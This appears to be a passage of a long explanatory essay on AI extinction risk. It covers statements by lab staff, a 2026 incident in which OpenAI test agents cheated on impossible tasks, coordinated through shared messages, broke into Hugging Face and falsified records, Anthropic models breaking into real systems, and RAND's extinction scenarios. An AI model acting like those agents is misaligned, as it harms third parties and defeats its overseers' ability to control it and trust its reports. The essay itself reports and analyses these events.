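CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes most of these. Reuters found another in the draft, where Anthropic told investors that models may detect when someone is testing them, and that this is "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge whether they are safe. MIRI, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, distrusts safety tests for nearly the same reason, though Anthropic doesn't share its conclusion that nobody should build a superintelligence.

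A prospectus describes risks to shareholders, so even a technology that humans can no longer supervise at all appears in it as something that "could adversely affect our business". The founders' letter in the same document is gentler, presenting the company as an effort to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about what it does to prevent a catastrophe. According to Reuters, it didn't disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research, though it had said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. It also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were uncertain. Investors weighing a possible existential risk might reasonably want more information.

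### What the staff have said

The bluntest statements have come from employees. Jacob Coxon, a mathematician by training, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His announcement soon had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he would no longer gain if the company's value rose.

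Coxon also explained why people who fear extinction go on building AI. He wrote that many at OpenAI haven't really taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but make the familiar argument that responsible people must get there first. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of what he posted. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", and thought that the company and its competitors would decide the fate of humanity within a year or two.

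Evan Hubinger answered him in public while still working at Anthropic, where he leads a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI that may outperform its supervisors, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He also said that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, so if he is right, the most worried employees are often those with the most reason to be careful about what they say.

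Coxon and Hubinger both qualified their warnings, but the qualifications were less widely repeated than the word "extinction". Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low, and that he fears a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Coxon told Cooper that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models can hack into things and damage infrastructure but can't outsmart humanity. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports both remarks. The qualifications don't weaken the warning much, since Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But neither man was warning about the products his employer was selling at the time.

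On October 5 Coxon testified to the New York City Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" to AI, and that this "could end in human extinction", as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. He gave no estimate of how likely extinction was. The council's proposals included a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems. Coxon thought it might help for a while, but that only slowing the development of the most powerful models would work in the long run, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

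Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, published video interviews that autumn with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the danger. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said a superintelligence would have nearly godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

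The interviews show that people inside the labs say such things on camera under their own names, but not how many of their colleagues would agree. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits the group isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety researchers are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. The only interviewee with experience at Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who went on to run Palisade.

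Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should certainly distrust her, because the lab pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls this the most honest answer in the series to the suspicion that warnings about AI are all marketing.

Resignations are less reliable evidence of what insiders believe, because people leave for different reasons. Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, told the New York council that AI companies were racing to build "our own adversary", meaning misaligned AI. But he had quit over his employer's willingness to permit "killer drones", according to Down To Earth's *We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans*.

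### What keeps people quiet

Coxon heard more fear in private than executives express in the press, and Axios' reporters had a similar impression after months of conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Those people sounded "increasingly spooked". The reporters also warned readers that such vague fears are impossible to check.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, made the agreement public. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo had risked his fortune by refusing to sign. Others who left before May 2024 may have kept quiet because of the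 agreement, so their silence is poor evidence that they weren't worried.

Staff may still hesitate to speak openly about the risk. In the autumn of 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, told the New York council that she had no part in the decision and didn't know whether that was why they were fired. She said the company protects employees who report safety concerns, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but these secrets were apparently about AI systems that had escaped control, which the public would most need to know about.

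OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the hearing only after the office of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit didn't attend, although Musk has talked about extinction for longer than almost any other executive.

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could, according to *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026). Dwyer said she didn't know, and didn't think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

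Dwyer's answer was better than Menin gave her credit for. Her rule, like the one in the pause letter, does not require a probability estimate. But anyone who adopts such a rule has to show that they follow it, and OpenAI had lost control of its own agents less than three months earlier. Altman had also just told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. He may not have meant anything catastrophic, but he did not say how bad those things could be.

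Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, was milder still. He told the council that getting AI wrong has "real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Three weeks later, Anthropic warned investors of existential risks to humanity.

### Which audiences hear about extinction

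| Date | Speaker and audience | Danger named | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman, to readers of his blog | Extinction | None |
| May 16, 2023 | Altman, to senators | "Significant harm to the world" | None |
| May 30, 2023 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, in a joint public statement | Extinction | None |
| September 2025 | Amodei, at a Washington conference | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
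| September 2026 | Hubinger, on social media | The death of all humans | Over 10% in ten years |
| October 5, 2026 | Dwyer, to city councillors | "Something catastrophic" | Declined to give one |
| October 5, 2026 | Graham, to city councillors | Harm to people, institutions and public trust | None |
| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic, to investors | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | None |
| November 2026 | Wang, on social media | Loss of control | None |

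Many people who build AI have said openly, under their own names, that it could kill everyone, and the heads of three frontier labs said so in one sentence in 2023. These statements are easy to find for anyone who follows the subject. The companies' representatives have been much less open with lawmakers. In both hearings they spoke of harm or catastrophe in general, and only a rival witness or an employee who had resigned was more specific. The employees who spoke most plainly about extinction were giving their own views, not their companies'.

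Customers probably hear the least about the risk. The television commercials that Serazio studied show AI organizing book clubs, and a person who uses a chatbot to plan dinner has little reason to read its maker's share prospectus. The warnings also seem to have little effect on when the companies release products. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for slower progress at the frontier. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of Opus, one of its most capable models. The release didn't strictly contradict the essay, since Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down together and Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk. But a customer who saw only the launch would be unlikely to guess that the head of the company had called for a slowdown.

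### Whether to say "everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that everyone would die, so they say it outright. Alexander, who reviewed their book on Astral Codex Ten, finds them cagey about the exact probability but guesses that they put it at around 95 to 99 per cent. He says most people in AI safety, himself included, think the chance of catastrophe is more like 5, 15 or 30 per cent. Someone with that view would misstate it by writing that everyone dies. Much of the difference in tone therefore comes from a difference in belief rather than in courage or tact.

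Another reason to state the risk openly is how much they ask for. Under the treaty proposed in the book, anyone without a licence could own only a few of the chips used to train AI, perhaps fewer than ten. For decades, governments would also ban research into training powerful models more efficiently. No government would accept all this just to protect public trust. Alexander, by contrast, jokes that he spends his time urging OpenAI to be 25 per cent more transparent, and he can ask for that without predicting human extinction.

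Alexander once helped to hand out grants for AI safety, and asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with Harvard graduates or Hinton on their side. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". He thinks MIRI and the more moderate groups are both honest, but he notices that each also believes its own way of talking is better publicity, which would be a lucky coincidence. The moderates expect calm language to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI expects the public to be tired of cautious phrases and ready to act if someone states the danger plainly. Soares has argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who sounds embarrassed by the danger teaches them not to take it seriously.

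Alexander's own theory of why people dismiss the danger suggests that stating it plainly may not be enough. He thinks people reason that the claim would change everything if it were true, that it isn't obviously true, and that changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must be false. He admits to dismissing warnings about falling sperm counts and dying bees this way. Dismissing such warnings has often served people well. Predictions of disastrous overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the disaster never came. But the same habit left people unprepared when Covid was still confined to China. Stating the risk more loudly doesn't give people who have heard many predictions of doom the reason they need to treat this one differently.

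He doesn't cite any experiment comparing the two ways of talking. He does mention that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion of AI are against it, and wonders whether exactly the right book could turn that hostility into a demand to stop. But people dislike AI for reasons such as jobs, art, cheating and water use, and might not be any readier to believe that it will kill them. He also recalls that he and others once doubted whether Yudkowsky should spend his time on a Harry Potter fan novel, which went on to draw many gifted students into AI safety. This is a good reason not to trust insiders' guesses about what will persuade people, but the novel won over bright young readers who liked long arguments, and they are a small part of the electorate.

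Blunt language can also make an argument easier to attack. Like Yudkowsky's 2023 article, the book openly discusses military strikes on countries that defy the ban. Alexander thinks this is ordinary arms control, but he would have said so in a single sentence, because hostile critics are eager to accuse Yudkowsky of wanting a nuclear war.

The same words can mean something different when an AI company's employee uses them. Newport titled his reply to Hubinger *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Nobody could read Yudkowsky's forecast as a threat, because he isn't building the AI and wants everyone else to stop. Hubinger works for a company that is building it, so readers ask why the company carries on. An employee who speaks plainly about extinction has to answer that question, which may be one reason company representatives prefer to talk about consequences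 for institutions.

Still, Hubinger stated the risk plainly without claiming more than he believed. He named the death of all humans, gave a probability and a time period, and said which systems he was worried about and which he wasn't. People who put the risk at 10 per cent can be just as specific, even though they can't honestly say that everyone will die.

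## Whether there is a path from today's systems to extinction

Hubinger and Coxon gave two of the bluntest warnings of 2026, yet both thought present models posed little or no danger of extinction. The dispute is over whether those models are early, weak versions of something that could kill everyone. Business Today reports that one MIT Technology Review contributor sees no realistic path to extinction from present capabilities, while another notes that some developments people once dismissed as speculative have become more plausible.

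Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. For the second route to end in extinction, AI systems would have to act against their operators' wishes and keep doing so when the operators tried to stop them. On either route, the attack would also have to reach everyone. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about how AI systems behave, and the RAND study mentioned earlier is about whether anything could kill everyone.

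### How a test became an attack

The attack on Hugging Face began with impossible tasks. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must use one particular security flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents were told that they would fail if they used any other method. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

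Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that people can't trust, later spent six unpaid days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared storage system. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

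The agents had worked out the secret strings within hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, so they expected an automatic grader to read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the strings they already had.

They also organized themselves. One agent with a large budget of computing time handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents whose time was running out passed their notes to others. Some ruined their own chances of passing in order to learn something useful to the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that no agent of similar ability could have done alone. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behavior.

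This bears on Kraus's hope that other AI agents would help people against a hostile one. Of the 533 agents using the message board around the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The investigators found only between three and six that considered telling a human, and none that did. Nobody had assigned these agents to guard anything, and an AI trained as a guard might do better. But the episode counts against expecting AI systems to report one another unless they are trained to.

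### What the agents were after

These models write out their reasoning before they act, which gave the investigators some evidence of why they joined. Stealing the answers, the motive reported in early accounts, was only one of several. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but didn't check the classifications in detail. By this classification, most agents had more than one motive: 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 sought passwords or computer access that might be useful more generally.

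The 66 are good evidence for the instrumental goals that MIRI predicts. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, looking for something useful to share.

In their written reasoning, many of the agents said that the attack was outside the task or questioned whether it was ethical, and the investigators found none that thought it was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, noted that its task was impossible and that others were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." The agents' reasoning contradicts a heading in Fortune (2026), which stated that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

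Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the records better. One agent refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner through an account the agents had hijacked, because it considered this manipulating a person.

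OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These actions support the claim that training can produce a system that understands a restriction and ignores it. The agents showed no sign of hostility, but MIRI's argument requires only indifference. They weren't completely indifferent, though their scruples rarely stopped them.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AI will have lasting aims. The agents passed on their notes, so their projects outlived individual agents, but the purpose of those projects was always to pass the test. Nobody knows whether the same models would pursue anything comparable across unrelated tasks, as the argument for extinction assumes a superintelligence would.

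When the agents tried to conceal something, they mostly meant to fool the grader. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all of them small experiments. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from humans. But they had about 1,300 records, many of them very long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

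### Whether people could stop them

People had little trouble stopping these agents. At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of them, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. The investigators think some outside process shut them down unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Several noticed that their stolen passwords no longer worked, and decided to wait or told the others. A superintelligence of the kind MIRI describes would have prepared for being shut down or locked out.

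OpenAI had already tried to correct the problem once. According to its technical report, the agents first communicated unexpectedly in May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the shared storage system, and on July 4 their activity caused it to fail. OpenAI paused several tests, replaced the system and wiped the old messages. It restarted its tests on July 7, and by the next evening the new agents had set up another message board.

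This did not require any agent to survive the clean-up, because new copies of similar models, facing similar tasks, found a similar way to cheat. Shutting down an agent does not remove the tendency that made it misbehave. Removing that tendency may require changes to the model's training. MIRI's argument is about a machine that would prevent people from doing either. The July attack shows that a company can fail to remove the tendency even while it can still easily shut down the agents.

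The company also has to notice that something is wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

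One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. A more capable system might leave fewer clues. But these agents left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could read them, so there could well be further warnings before AI becomes that careful.

### Anthropic's break-ins and a shelved model

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 computer systems. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

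These break-ins show that dangerous behavior during tests has occurred at more than one company. They are less clear evidence of disobedience than the Hugging Face attack, because a model told to attack a practice target may still be following its instructions if the test accidentally lets it reach a real one. The harm is just as real, but better test design would prevent it. Better design wouldn't be enough to stop a model that attacks a target it knows is off limits.

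Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits. OpenAI had had more than two months to learn from the Hugging Face attack and had strong reason to fix the problem, so this is some evidence that the problem is hard. The report doesn't show how dangerous the model was, because exceeding those limits could mean anything from changing the wrong file to attacking another company.

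The decision also shows that testing can work, since OpenAI found the fault and held the model back. But keeping a model from the public doesn't prevent an accident inside the company. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to sell.

### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. To cause extinction, an AI would also need a way to kill every human being, and RAND's 2025 study is an unusually careful attempt to work out what that might be. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which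 AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and a disaster that left survivors didn't count. They didn't estimate the probability of extinction or ask whether an AI would want to cause it. They considered three threats.

**Nuclear war.** The world's nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. The RAND team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. The explosions couldn't hit everyone directly, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, RAND also thought that strict safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present".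 That could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions, though the physical limits would remain.

The RAND team considered disease a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only about 4,000 alive, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The researchers thought a deliberate attack might come close to this, but some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them too. Gulf News notes that in RAND's scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack, rather than an AI acting alone.

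The team concluded that ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could leave people nowhere to live. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but an AI would have to organize production of the gases without international monitors stopping it.

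RAND found that one threat would almost certainly leave survivors, but it couldn't rule out extinction from the other two. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people gave it enough access and authority.

### Why the last survivors matter

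An attacker trying to cause human extinction has to succeed everywhere, because humanity survives if a large enough group escapes in one place. This partly reverses the advantage that people who worry about AI often point out, which is that an attacker needs only one attack that works while a defender has to block them all.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities could each keep humanity going, and an attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance that it destroys them all is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000, so humanity would almost certainly survive even though nearly everyone would die.

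But if the attacker tries again, and the second attempt is just as likely to destroy each surviving community, a community's chance of surviving both attempts falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance that all 1,000 are destroyed rises to about 90 per cent. An AI that had already defeated the world's governments could keep trying indefinitely.

This suggests a weakness in RAND's approach. The team examined three ways of killing people, but a machine might take over first and kill people later. Conquerors don't usually need to kill a whole population to rule it. A few demonstrations of force might make the rest surrender, and the new ruler could then take its time finding survivors. A superintelligence might also use a method RAND didn't examine.

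Taking over first doesn't make extinction certain, though. The AI would still need a reason to hunt down scattered people who could no longer threaten it. MIRI argues that it would want the resources they live on, or that its industry would make the Earth uninhabitable. Both scenarios require the AI to keep expanding for a long time without human help.

### What an AI would need

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about each.

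| What RAND says an AI would need | What the 2026 incidents show |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | No sign of one. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test |
| Control of the physical systems behind the threat | Agents broke into computers, but not weapons or factories |
| The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide long enough to succeed | Agents falsified some records, mainly to fool a grader. OpenAI missed warning signs |
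| The ability to continue without people to support it | None. The agents depended on computers that people owned and could switch off |

MIRI would dispute the first requirement, that the AI must have the objective of causing extinction. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but MIRI's scenario of runaway industry doesn't require any wish to kill people. RAND didn't study that scenario, so its finding doesn't refute it. An AI without that objective would still need the other capabilities, except perhaps the ability to win people's help, which it wouldn't need if it had enough robots.

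The second and fourth requirements currently protect us the most. Gulf News reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 of a swarm of AI agents that might be capable of "taking over" the internet within months and causing billions of dollars in damage. Attacks on power grids or water systems could kill people, but damaging the grid would also threaten the AI's electricity supply. An AI that destroyed society before it could mine, build and repair for itself would soon stop working.

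Robots could change this. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND says that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh their risks in most contexts. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build robots that can run factories and power stations, so an AI might become able to survive without people even though nobody intended that.

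Vermeer accepts that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people want its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance. These measures would help against human attackers as well as AI. But they address the threats RAND examined, and would do little against a superintelligence that found another method.

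### The demand for a scenario

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* that the people behind the one-sentence extinction statement hadn't explained how extinction would happen. "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations," he wrote (Stuff, 2023). Apart from weapons, he didn't see how the dangers listed by the Center for AI Safety could kill everyone. He said he wanted to reduce any risk but thought such a vague warning was bound to cause alarm.

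Three years later, Coxon admitted to some of the same difficulty. According to Gulf News, he wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, but that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the newspaper that these arguments were science fiction and appealed to a "childish style of thinking".

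Cristianini is right that the statement gave no explanation. A team of sceptics at RAND has since partly met his demand for one by describing two ways in which an AI might conceivably cause extinction and what it would need to carry them out. A more exact account might be dangerous to publish, since a complete plan for a biological attack would help anyone who wanted to carry it out. That is a good reason to omit technical details, but not the general steps.

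Yudkowsky and Soares reply with their chess analogy, in which an amateur knows that he will lose to Stockfish but not how. But the amateur can be confident because chess programs have beaten people in an enormous number of games under the same rules. No AI has ever fought humanity, so proponents have to infer from what AI does in other fields that a superintelligence would win, and their critics question that inference.

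Whether the better player wins also depends on the game. No superintelligence could beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because anyone who plays correctly can force a draw. The best chess program will lose with only a king against a competent opponent who has a king and a queen. So before applying the analogy, we need to know whether the physical world is more like an ordinary game of chess or more like these two cases. RAND's counts of warheads, people and places to hide are one way to find out.

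The rules of chess also stay the same throughout the game. Yudkowsky and Soares count the real world's extra moves as an advantage for the stronger mind, but people have more moves too. They could cut off the power, ask other countries for help, or refuse to build a superintelligence in the first place. Some of these would work only before a superintelligence became powerful, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act early.

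Finally, a chess move takes effect as soon as the player makes it, but a factory takes time to build however clever the plan is. Suppose a project takes people two years of thinking and two years of building. A machine that thinks ten thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under two hours, but the building would still take two years. A superintelligence might find a plan that needed much less building, but how much less depends on physics and engineering, so we can't work it out from an analogy with chess.

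The analogy is a good reason not to demand a prediction of exactly how an AI would win, but it isn't evidence that an AI could win or that winning would mean killing everyone.

### What would change each side's mind

METR called for independent investigators to answer questions that the Hugging Face inquiry couldn't cover. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether their behavior came from particular parts of their training, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

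The answers should matter to both sides. Suppose OpenAI traced the attack to particular rewards in training and changed them, and more capable models then respected limits even in situations the new training hadn't covered. That would support critics who regard alignment as an engineering problem. If each fix worked only until a stronger model found a way around it, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a better case. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is slight evidence for their view, but a single model isn't enough to establish a pattern.

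Evidence that AI systems have lasting aims should change more minds than another attack by agents trying to get a better score, because both sides already expect AI systems to cheat for rewards. An AI might pursue the same unassigned goal in several unrelated tasks, try to keep that goal when developers retrained it, or hide it from people rather than from an automatic grader. The Hugging Face attack showed none of these. But if agents regularly refused to join such attacks and reported them to humans, even when they had no reason to think anyone was checking, there would be much more support for Kraus's hope that AI could help to police AI.

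None of this would show whether an AI could kill everyone. The most useful evidence on that question may come from ordinary industry. To outlive humanity, a superintelligence would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people currently run the mines, power stations and factories that supply them. If those could operate for years without human workers, RAND's fourth requirement would offer much less protection. Researchers can measure progress towards that without knowing an AI's goals.

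## What expert probabilities of extinction are worth

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so people who want a number ask experts. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a personal estimate, which researchers call a p(doom). Several organizations have also run surveys of hundreds or thousands of people. The typical answer has ranged from under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, depending on who answered and how the question was worded.

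### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish on AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the third survey, which ran in October 2023. In that survey, 2,778 people took part, about 15 per cent of those invited.

One question was how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 people was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. IFLScience reported the 5 per cent as the mean, understating the average by more than two-thirds.

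Other respondents got different versions of the question. When it covered only the next 100 years, the median was still 5 per cent. When it asked about human inability to control future AI causing the same outcomes, the median doubled to 10 per cent. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

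AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that the organizers emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

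The median doubled in fourteen months, but this probably overstates the rise in alarm, because the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few change their answers. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given about 10 per cent or more.

The respondents disagreed on what to do. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. More of them had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent). Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.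 A person can put a 10 per cent chance on a distant catastrophe and still worry more about next year's election, but the contrast may also mean that some people don't believe their own 10 per cent the way they would believe a doctor who gave them the same odds.

### Who is answering

The response rate has fallen with each survey whose figures are given here. In the first, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of 1,634 researchers replied, or 21 per cent. If people who worry about AI are more willing to answer, a low response rate can badly distort the result. Suppose only 30 per cent of all the researchers invited in 2024 would have given a chance of 10 per cent or more. If they were about two and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up roughly 51 per cent of respondents, the share AI Impacts found.

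There is no evidence that this happened. Grace and her colleagues looked for such bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Grace complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are. But the organizers can check only for differences they have data on, and they don't know what the people who didn't reply think about extinction.

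Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different objection, that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens it. The wording effects make this plausible. Selection may also bias the results, because people who doubt that AI will become important are less likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this effect among the weaknesses of expert surveys. On the other hand, people at the frontier labs are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to. If Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior ones, this under-representation could make the survey's figures too low.

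The Harvard study shows how much the choice of people can matter. The audience at a public event about AI risk answered an adapted version of the 2023 question, and their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. Some of the difference came from changes to the question, which now described "unimpeded" AI development, and from the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But the respondents had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so they were not a random sample.

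*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The answers centred on 10 per cent, but this is poor evidence that 10 per cent is right, because the models learned from human writing, which includes reports of the human surveys.

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might be the wrong group to ask. *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) calculates risk from how likely a hazard is, how much is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed things are. If AI helped somebody make a terrible virus, the virus would be the hazard, and virologists and public health experts would know more than AI researchers about how many people it could kill. This is a good reason to ask other experts too. But virologists don't know whether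 a superintelligence would try to release a virus, so no single profession can answer the whole question.

### Specialists and superforecasters

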